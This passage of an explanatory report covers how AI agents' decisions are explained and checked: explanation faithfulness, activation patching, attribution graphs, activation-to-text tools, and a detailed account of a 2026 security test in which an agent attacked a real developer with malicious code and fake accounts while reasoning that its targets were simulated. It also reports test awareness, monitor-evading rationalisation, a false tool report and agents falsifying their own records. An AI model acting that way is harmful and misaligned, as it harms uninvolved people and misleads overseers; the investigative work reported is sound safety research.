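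Removing the story shortens the prompt and may make it seem incomplete. The colleague could also substitute a story of similar length about another company, or edit the original story to report that the strike has ended. If all three changes lower the forecast, the strike itself probably raised the earlier forecast.

The test shows that the strike affected the decision, but not that it did so through the written reasoning. The agent writes new reasoning in every run, so the article could affect the forecast and the reasoning separately. To find out whether the reasoning affects the forecast, the colleague would have to edit the reasoning and leave the article unchanged.

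The colleague also cannot discover a factor that the agent never mentioned by removing only the factors it did mention. If the order of the suppliers' names affected the choice, nothing in the explanation would show it, and someone would have to think of swapping the names.

### The case for imperfect explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests measure the wrong thing. They expect the failures these tests look for to disappear as models improve, even if the explanations don't get any better. They propose instead to measure how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

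They use the two-phase method from the first section, in which a predictor guesses before and after reading the explanation, and divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

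Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions gave the model a short profile and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The two questions in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two details. Five other models acted as predictors.

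Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed 11% to 37% of the gap. The chain of thought also helped when Mayne and colleagues used it in place of the explanation written for the user.

A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had behaved the same way on the question, even when the other models were stronger. This is probably the best evidence that a model's own explanation contains some information about how that model decides, and not just a good argument for the answer.

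The explanations can also mislead badly. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

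The model's decision in the next case didn't match the principle stated in its first explanation. A reader who checked that explanation for validity would have found nothing wrong, because it applied the principle correctly.

The defence holds on average, for new cases close to the original, and mainly for someone who can tolerate some wrong predictions. The colleague could reasonably use the purchasing agent's explanations to guess how it would treat a similar supplier next week. The explanations are much weaker evidence about why it made one particular decision, because nobody can tell from the text whether that explanation is among the misleading 7%. The evidence also comes mostly from short profiles with a yes-or-no answer. An agent that has read dozens of documents and called several tools has many more possible reasons that its explanation could omit.

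An explanation also contains statements people can check, which makes it useful even if it isn't faithful. For example, the colleague can check whether there is a strike. If there isn't, the manufacturer has a good reason to reconsider the order. If there is, the order may be sensible even if the agent placed it for some other reason.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

The written steps are most likely to matter when the model can't solve the problem without them. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A single pass through the model can't reliably carry out a chain of steps whose length depends on the intermediate results. If the model writes those results down, it can read them back and continue from there, so in a long calculation the text is part of the computation. For an easier question, the model may already have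 an answer before it starts writing, and the text may add little.

The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that newer models can solve harder maths problems than earlier ones without writing out the steps, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes better unwritten reasoning to initial training that makes a model better at predicting text and to certain changes to a model's architecture. Developers are likely to continue both, since they want more capable models.

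Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that concepts inside a model can affect its answer without appearing in the reasoning it writes out. The purchasing agent's forecast needs only a few facts and a rough judgement, so its model could probably have reached a figure near 70% before it wrote anything about the strike.

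## Can looking inside the model show why it decided?

If the purchasing agent's model chooses a supplier before it writes anything about the strike, the reason may be missing from its text but still show in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Anyone with the model's weights can read these numbers, overwrite some of them and see whether the decision changes.

A model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on an updated list of numbers for every token. Each activation is therefore identified by its layer and token. The activation at the word "strike" mostly reflects that word in an early layer, while in a late layer the activation at the last token has to contain whatever the model needs to choose the next token. The numbers have no labels,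 so it is hard to work out what they represent and which of them matter.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose the purchasing agent uses an open-weight model. The colleague leaves out the trade bulletin, which also reported the strike, and prepares two versions of the newspaper article that differ only in whether the supplier's workers have "begun" or "ended" a strike. To keep the test simple, the colleague has the model name the first or second supplier without writing any reasoning first.

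Let d be the logit of "second" minus the logit of "first". At temperature 1, if these are the only two options, the chance of choosing the second supplier is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). With "begun", d is 2.0 and the chance is 88%. With "ended", d is −1.0 and the chance is 27%. The colleague now reruns the "ended" version, but overwrites one activation with the one saved from the same position in the "begun" run. The share of the strike's effect that this restores is

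(d_patched − d_ended) / (d_begun − d_ended)

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Activation copied from the "begun" run | d | Chance of second supplier | Share restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The changed word, layer 5 | 1.9 | 87% | 97% |
| The changed word, layer 40 | −0.7 | 33% | 10% |
| A late delivery in the ledger, layer 40 | −1.0 | 27% | 0% |
| The last token before the choice, layer 40 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% |

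The first row is expected, because in layer 5 nearly all the difference between the two runs is still at the changed word. By layer 40, most of it has reached the last token. The table doesn't show what the copied activation represents. It could be the strike, a high risk of delay or just the word "second". To find out, the colleague could copy the same activation into a run where the model has to give a percentage instead of a name. If the activation represents only the word "second", the percentage shouldn't rise.

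Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used a related technique called steering, which adds or subtracts one pattern in the activations instead of copying a whole activation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. They proposed that a pattern associated with refusal kept the model's attention away from the correct option. To test this, they subtracted the pattern while leaving the statement in the prompt, and accuracy rose to 93%. This is good evidence that the pattern affects the model's answers, but it comes from one small model, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

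### Attribution graphs

A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears when the text has some recognisable property, such as a mention of a strike. An attribution graph traces a path from features of the prompt, through intermediate features, to the answer. For the purchasing agent, the path might run from "strike" through "delivery delay" to "second supplier".

Individual neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually train a second model to find the features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers replace parts of the original model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. They run the prompt through this replacement model, record which features are active, and estimate how much each one contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph of these contributions therefore describes an approximation of the original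 model. To confirm a path in the graph, researchers have to change its features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses an attribution graph to explain a false report by an agent. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Another method had suggested that the model worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that figure. The graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did.

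The user received a correct number but a misleading impression of where it came from, and an outsider could not have discovered the problem by checking the arithmetic. But this is a single transcript, so it doesn't show how often such graphs are right. The two methods also agree only in part, since the graph showed that the model had used the tool's result too, though less strongly.

Some researchers doubt that a second model is necessary. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that a network's own neurons are understandable if one studies them properly. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, apparently at random, but Cammarata found that it was detecting a V shape common to both. If this holds for large language models, two parties would have one less trained tool to share and argue about. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis,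 and others are less optimistic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

### Translating activations into text

Other tools turn activations into ordinary sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a copy of the model with extra training that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. The colleague could ask one whether the purchasing agent's model predicts a delay. Developers train oracles on questions whose answers they know, such as what a hidden system prompt contains. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests them on tasks less similar to their training,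 including recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic doesn't need known answers. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
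3. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. On three Claude models, the method scored 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares lists of numbers, not claims, so a high score doesn't show that the description is true. The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't reduce the rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

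Interventions provide better evidence than the score. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. If the original description had captured the plan, the rhyme should have changed to match the edit. It did so about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

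"Mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second test avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model became much more likely to give an odd number, and the edit worked better than a random change to the activations.

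The tool also helped researchers find a flaw in the training data, which anyone with that data could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

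### Would someone else find the same explanation?

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour. For example, a network could compute the rule "A or B, but not both" by checking for "A or B" and then ruling out "A and B", or by looking separately for "A without B" and "B without A". Both methods give the same outputs, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that looking inside a network often doesn't settle which explanation is right. The researchers studied networks trained on simple logical rules and small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits, or subsets of the network's parts, that reproduced the same behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations.

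The problem persists in larger models, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It kept the task the same, varied the input text, and found different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. Someone who saw only the differences might wrongly conclude that the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of text. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied the analysis, using choices that a researcher could reasonably defend, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. In that case, if a company files one explanation with an auditor, that explanation partly reflects its analyst's preferences.

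The results can also depend on how neurons are disabled. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two ways of doing this: setting neurons to zero, and replacing their values with values from another input (a form of patching). The two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. One possible reason is that a neuron may rarely be zero, so setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. The study also tested every subset of the neuron groups it examined and found that alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A purchasing decision close to the 60% threshold would therefore probably be among the harder ones to explain.

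The verbaliser also samples its text at temperature 1, so the same activation can get a different description each time. In the reward experiment, the researchers therefore averaged the edits from five descriptions and repeated the procedure ten times. Asking the tool how sure it is may not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that when researchers steered an oracle, its stated confidence did not reflect the uncertainty visible in its activations.

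Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare interpretability research to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance findings. A patching study can go wrong in the same way. With 60 layers and 3,000 tokens, there are 180,000 activations to test, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,800 of them even if none mattered. Several popular methods also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

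Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For the purchasing agent, the manufacturer could repeat the patching test on 100 pairs of articles and report a range for the share restored, along with the result for a network with random weights. It should also report how the answer changes under other reasonable methods, since a narrow range from one method doesn't show that other methods would agree.

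### An explanation for a purpose

The usual reply to these problems is that an explanation is useful if it predicts the effects of the interventions that matter for its use, even if it isn't unique. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), when it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help solve them.

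Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model might have improved, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers investigated by steering the model against this awareness. They needed an intervention that reduced the awareness without disrupting everything else, but they didn't need to know every step by which the model recognised a test.

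By this standard, the colleague can accept either of two circuits if both correctly predict what the purchasing agent does when the strike ends or the first supplier cuts its price. The reply is convincing when the circuits are interchangeable, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, but much weaker when they aren't, because two defensible explanations may then predict different decisions. Someone also has to choose which interventions matter, and a poor choice could hide a difference between the circuits' predictions.

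### What a second party needs to check an explanation

Suppose the manufacturer tells the customer that the strike report raised the model's estimate of delay, and that this estimate led to the order. To check this, the customer or its auditor needs the weights, the exact prompt and the same trained tools, such as the replacement model or the verbaliser, because a newly trained tool may give different features or descriptions. Researchers increasingly share such tools for open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code, trained files and an online demonstration for a tool that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

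The manufacturer should also state its prediction before anyone runs the test. For example, it might predict that copying the layer-40 activation at the last token will switch the choice to the second supplier in at least 30 of 40 new cases. The prediction has to specify the layer, the token and the strength of any steering. The "rabbit" experiment worked only when the steering was strong enough, and someone who is free to adjust the strength after seeing the results is more likely to get the expected one. The manufacturer could send the customer a hash of the prediction before the test and reveal the text afterwards.

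Testing investigators on a case where someone knows the answer is also useful. In Anthropic's blind auditing exercise, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, then gave four other teams the model and a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, these teams were told about one of the 52 unwanted behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its root cause. Similarly, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies Anthropic's graph method to a mechanism that researchers already understand.

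### Closed models and very long runs

If the purchasing agent uses a closed model, neither the manufacturer nor the customer can do any of this. The activation fingerprints used to identify a model don't help, because they are heavily compressed and nobody can use them to change the run. The customer could send its proposed interventions to the provider, but would have to trust the reported results or find an auditor with access to the weights. Studying a similar open-weight model would produce only hypotheses about the model that made the decision. Even investigators on site may lack access. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR could not query the main model involved in a security incident at OpenAI.

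Long runs are difficult to interpret even with access to the weights. Patching needs two runs with matching positions, but an agent's runs often diverge early and stop lining up. Researchers can get around this by replaying the record up to a single decision and patching the model there. This can explain the decision given the context, but not how the earlier steps led to that context.

The amount of text is also a problem. Suppose a run has 5,000 steps of 400 tokens each, or two million tokens. Describing every token's activation in 100 words would produce 200 million words. To look for signs that a model suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. Sampling can work for a suspicion that lasts through much of a run. But if the crucial passage is only 200 tokens long, a random sample of 50 tokens from the two-million-token run has about a 0.5% chance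 of including any of it. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with "agentic behaviour and long chains of thought".

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and translating activations into text has been more tractable.

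Changes in the models are another reason for the shift. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that investigations of harmful behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its context drove the decision.

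Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

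## What did investigators learn when they reran a real incident?

In July 2026 an AI agent in a British government security test attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. In its written reasoning, the agent described them as simulated characters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model, each reran parts of the attack under changed conditions to find out why it happened. Both published their results on 23 October 2026.

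### The incident

The agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a "capture the flag" exercise. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

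In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, a real developer with no connection to the exercise, rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI said its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had partly enabled the behaviour, according to The Record. Some exercises also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

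AISI had a record of the run, but the record did not establish what the agent had believed. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### How AISI reran the decision

A long run eventually outgrows the amount of text a model can take in. The harness then replaces the history with a summary and carries on from there, a step called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this step to change what the agent knew:

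1. They stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and produced a summary of everything up to that point.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary. For example, "personas" became "people".
3. They made up to 16 further edits to clarify the situation. One said that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people.
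4. They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person.

No tool call reached the internet. Another language model wrote the tool results, using information from the original transcripts. Each model had 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16. Claude Opus 5 classified the outcomes, and preparing an attack counted as continuing it.

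The rerun was a replication, since nobody tried to recover the original output. Every run began with the attack already under way, so the rerun tested only whether the agent would stop.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its actions did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% Wilson interval 87% to 100%).

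Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, in which they repeated that the people were real and told the agent to undo what it had done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%). The agent may have given this instruction less weight because instructions about scope normally come from the developer or user, not from a summary.

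The clarifications gave Mythos 5 good evidence that the people were real, but they changed only its answers, not its actions. So the obvious explanation, that it attacked because it thought the people were simulated, fails, at least in its simplest form. An explicit order was much more effective at stopping the attack than facts about who would be hurt.

One reason for caution about this result is that even the fully clarified summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps. Some of the persistence may therefore come from following a written plan, and a rerun with the plan deleted would show how much. However, Claude Opus 5.5 received the same summary and never attacked, so the plan doesn't force every model to attack.

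A correct answer to a question doesn't show that the agent had the harm in mind while it was attacking. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The question may have raised a subject that the agent would otherwise have ignored. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that, because AISI tested the answers separately from the actions, the results don't mean that Mythos 5 received a warning and carried on in every trial. Asking the question during a run, and leaving the answer in the agent's context, would help to show whether the agent had overlooked the harm or disregarded it. If the agent then stopped, it had probably overlooked the harm.

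Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

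### Does the behaviour occur in other situations?

The incident could have been a fluke of that one exercise, so AISI also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has failed at a security challenge and could turn to someone outside the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that person, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

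| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
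| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The models' stated reasons matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, so it might attack if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the context limit before finishing.

### Bad arguments that all pointed one way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. Five of them were:

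| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The project contains a file of instructions for the Claude coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use the assistant |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real profiles do |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme |
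| A real exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider | 17% | This assumes that the attack is part of the exercise |
| The date is in 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

An observation is evidence for a simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality. The first reason may count as some evidence by that standard, since someone who built a fake target for an AI attack might well include such a file. But it is weak evidence at best, and Mythos 5 treated it as close to proof.

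Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons per answer than any other model in the comparison, and every invalid reason the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, in which the agent reaches whichever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability alone doesn't explain them.

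The counts alone are not very strong evidence for this. The maintainer was real, so answering "real" required few bad arguments, and a model that usually answered "simulated" was bound to produce more of them.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers took the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task, and it gave more invalid reasons. Nothing it learned along the way justified the change. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from each run and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, favoured one in one run, and were neutral in six.

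This suggests that the attack influenced the conclusion at least as much as the reverse. However, a model that tends to keep its answers consistent with its earlier actions would show the same trend, even without any drive to complete the task.

Reasoning of this kind also makes it harder to monitor agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

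### What Anthropic found

Anthropic studied the transcripts of the same attack and the other eight runs with unsanctioned actions. Its researchers also restarted the attack from different points. Tech Times UK reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of the continuations that began in the middle or later stages. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5%.

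These figures are consistent with AISI's. If the true chance of stopping was 5%, there was about a 28% chance that all 25 of AISI's fully clarified runs would continue, so it is not surprising that none stopped. The agreement is useful because the two organisations used different methods, though they shared the transcripts and discussed their findings with each other as they worked.

According to XenoSpectrum's summary of Anthropic's reruns, the model attacked less often when it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. A check before the agent commits to a plan may therefore be more effective than a warning afterwards.

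The two organisations also largely agree on the diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) had already named motivated reasoning as one of two problems behind such incidents, along with the harmful pursuit of narrow tasks.

Neither investigation shows whether the false belief caused the attack. According to Tech Times UK's summary, AISI cautioned that the reasoning may have merely justified a strategy the model was already pursuing. As with the purchasing agent's news story, changing the input can't answer this question, so investigators would have to edit the reasoning itself. If the agent still attacked after a line such as "the maintainer is a real person, so I must treat this as real" was inserted, the claim about simulation was probably a rationalisation. Anthropic could also check the model's activations for signs that it represented the maintainer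 as real during the attack.

### Why do newer models attack less?

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models attack far less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI replies that the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

AISI has some evidence for its doubt. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would stay within its limits, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so the newer models would probably attack less even if training had only made them more suspicious. But both explanations could be partly right, and a model that mentions a test in its reasoning might have held back even without that suspicion.

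The two explanations make different predictions about a newer model that has no suspicion. If training is responsible, its attack rate should stay near zero, and if suspicion is responsible, the rate should rise. Researchers could test this in several ways:

- Compare runs of the same model with and without suspicion in the reasoning. This is cheap, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.
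- Make the scenarios more realistic until the model stops mentioning tests. AISI is already working on this.
- Steer the model's activations against awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Train two copies of a model, one without the newer alignment training, and compare them at similar levels of suspicion.

The third test is probably the best value. It goes straight to the disputed cause and doesn't require training a new model.

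### A simulated rerun changes the belief under study

In July, Mythos 5 wrongly wrote that its targets were simulated. In AISI's reruns, the same sentence would have been true, because a language model was generating the maintainer's behaviour. One of the clarifications told the agent that it was on the live public internet, which was true in July but false in the rerun. If the agent realises that it is in a simulation, the experiment no longer shows how it treats people it has reason to think are real.

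Investigators can't repeat the run on the real internet because the agent might harm another developer, so they can only check whether it noticed that its tool results were simulated. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 9% of the reruns. Leaving out those runs would not change the main result, because all 25 of the fully clarified runs continued. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis.

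The problem is greater in the 100 scenarios where a language model simulated everything from the start. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% attack rate could therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of its task, whether or not they could hurt anyone.

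Suspicion can bias the results in either direction. A model may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are fictional, or behave better than usual if it thinks researchers are testing its conduct. It can suspect both in a single run, and nobody can predict which suspicion will have more effect.

Asking a model what it believes can also change the belief. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned an alignment test while it worked on the scenarios, but when researchers asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified one in 45% of its answers. Some of those answers may report a suspicion it already had, and others may be guesses that the question prompted.

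Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Their best argument is that models also say this when it is false. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI has reported that its models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, which was real work. If a company dismissed every such case as play-acting, it would also dismiss some real attacks. The recommendation seems right for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't make the attack rate in a simulation a good estimate of the rate in real use.

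### How much can outside investigators see?

AISI had unusually good access. It owned the transcripts, could run Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, and could read the model's full reasoning. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked with unredacted transcripts, and a larger group used versions without the sensitive details. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

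METR had already taken part in a shorter inquiry at OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them process the data at unusually high speed, and made staff available to answer questions. The investigators took no payment.

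Their inquiry mostly covered one week of the agents' activity. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could state publicly whether a removal mattered to their conclusions. They wrote that no removal did, except where the report noted otherwise.

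Some of the agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which is a good reason to capture tool calls independently of the agent.

METR wants future investigators to have more access than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what it asks for:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
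- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interviews with staff;
- the ability to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR on four other incidents is closer to a full investigation, because it gives METR a wider set of transcripts, access to staff and eight weeks to work.

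Access to training matters most for explaining the Mythos 5 incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They had no detailed information about the training, so they could show that the behaviour recurs but not what caused it.

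## How are agents' research findings and proofs checked?

AISI and Anthropic took about three months to publish their findings about one attack by one agent. Research agents produce claims much faster. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works for up to 12 hours and writes reports averaging 75 to 100 claims each. If readers had to investigate every claim from scratch, the agent would save them little time, so most work in this area tries to make each claim quicker to check. This work has gone furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check a whole proof, although people still have to work out what the proof establishes and why it works.

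### Linking each claim to its evidence

Claim-level auditing means linking each important statement in a report to the specific code, data or passage that supports it. A reader can then check one statement without reconstructing the whole run. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call a research agent auditable only if independent reviewers can use the report, the provenance graph and the cited sources to verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The agent is not auditable if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece its reasoning together from logs.

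Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

- coverage: the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources;
- soundness: the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim;
- contradiction transparency: the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions;
- audit effort: the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In one worked example with illustrative figures, an agent has to say whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents. It finds four sources and makes three claims, one of which is that looking things up is best for all factual tasks. Only one claim has a valid path to a source, so coverage is 33%. One citation in four supports its claim, so soundness is 25%. Two of the sources contradict claims in the agent's report, which mentions neither conflict. Someone who checked only whether the cited papers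 existed would have found nothing wrong.

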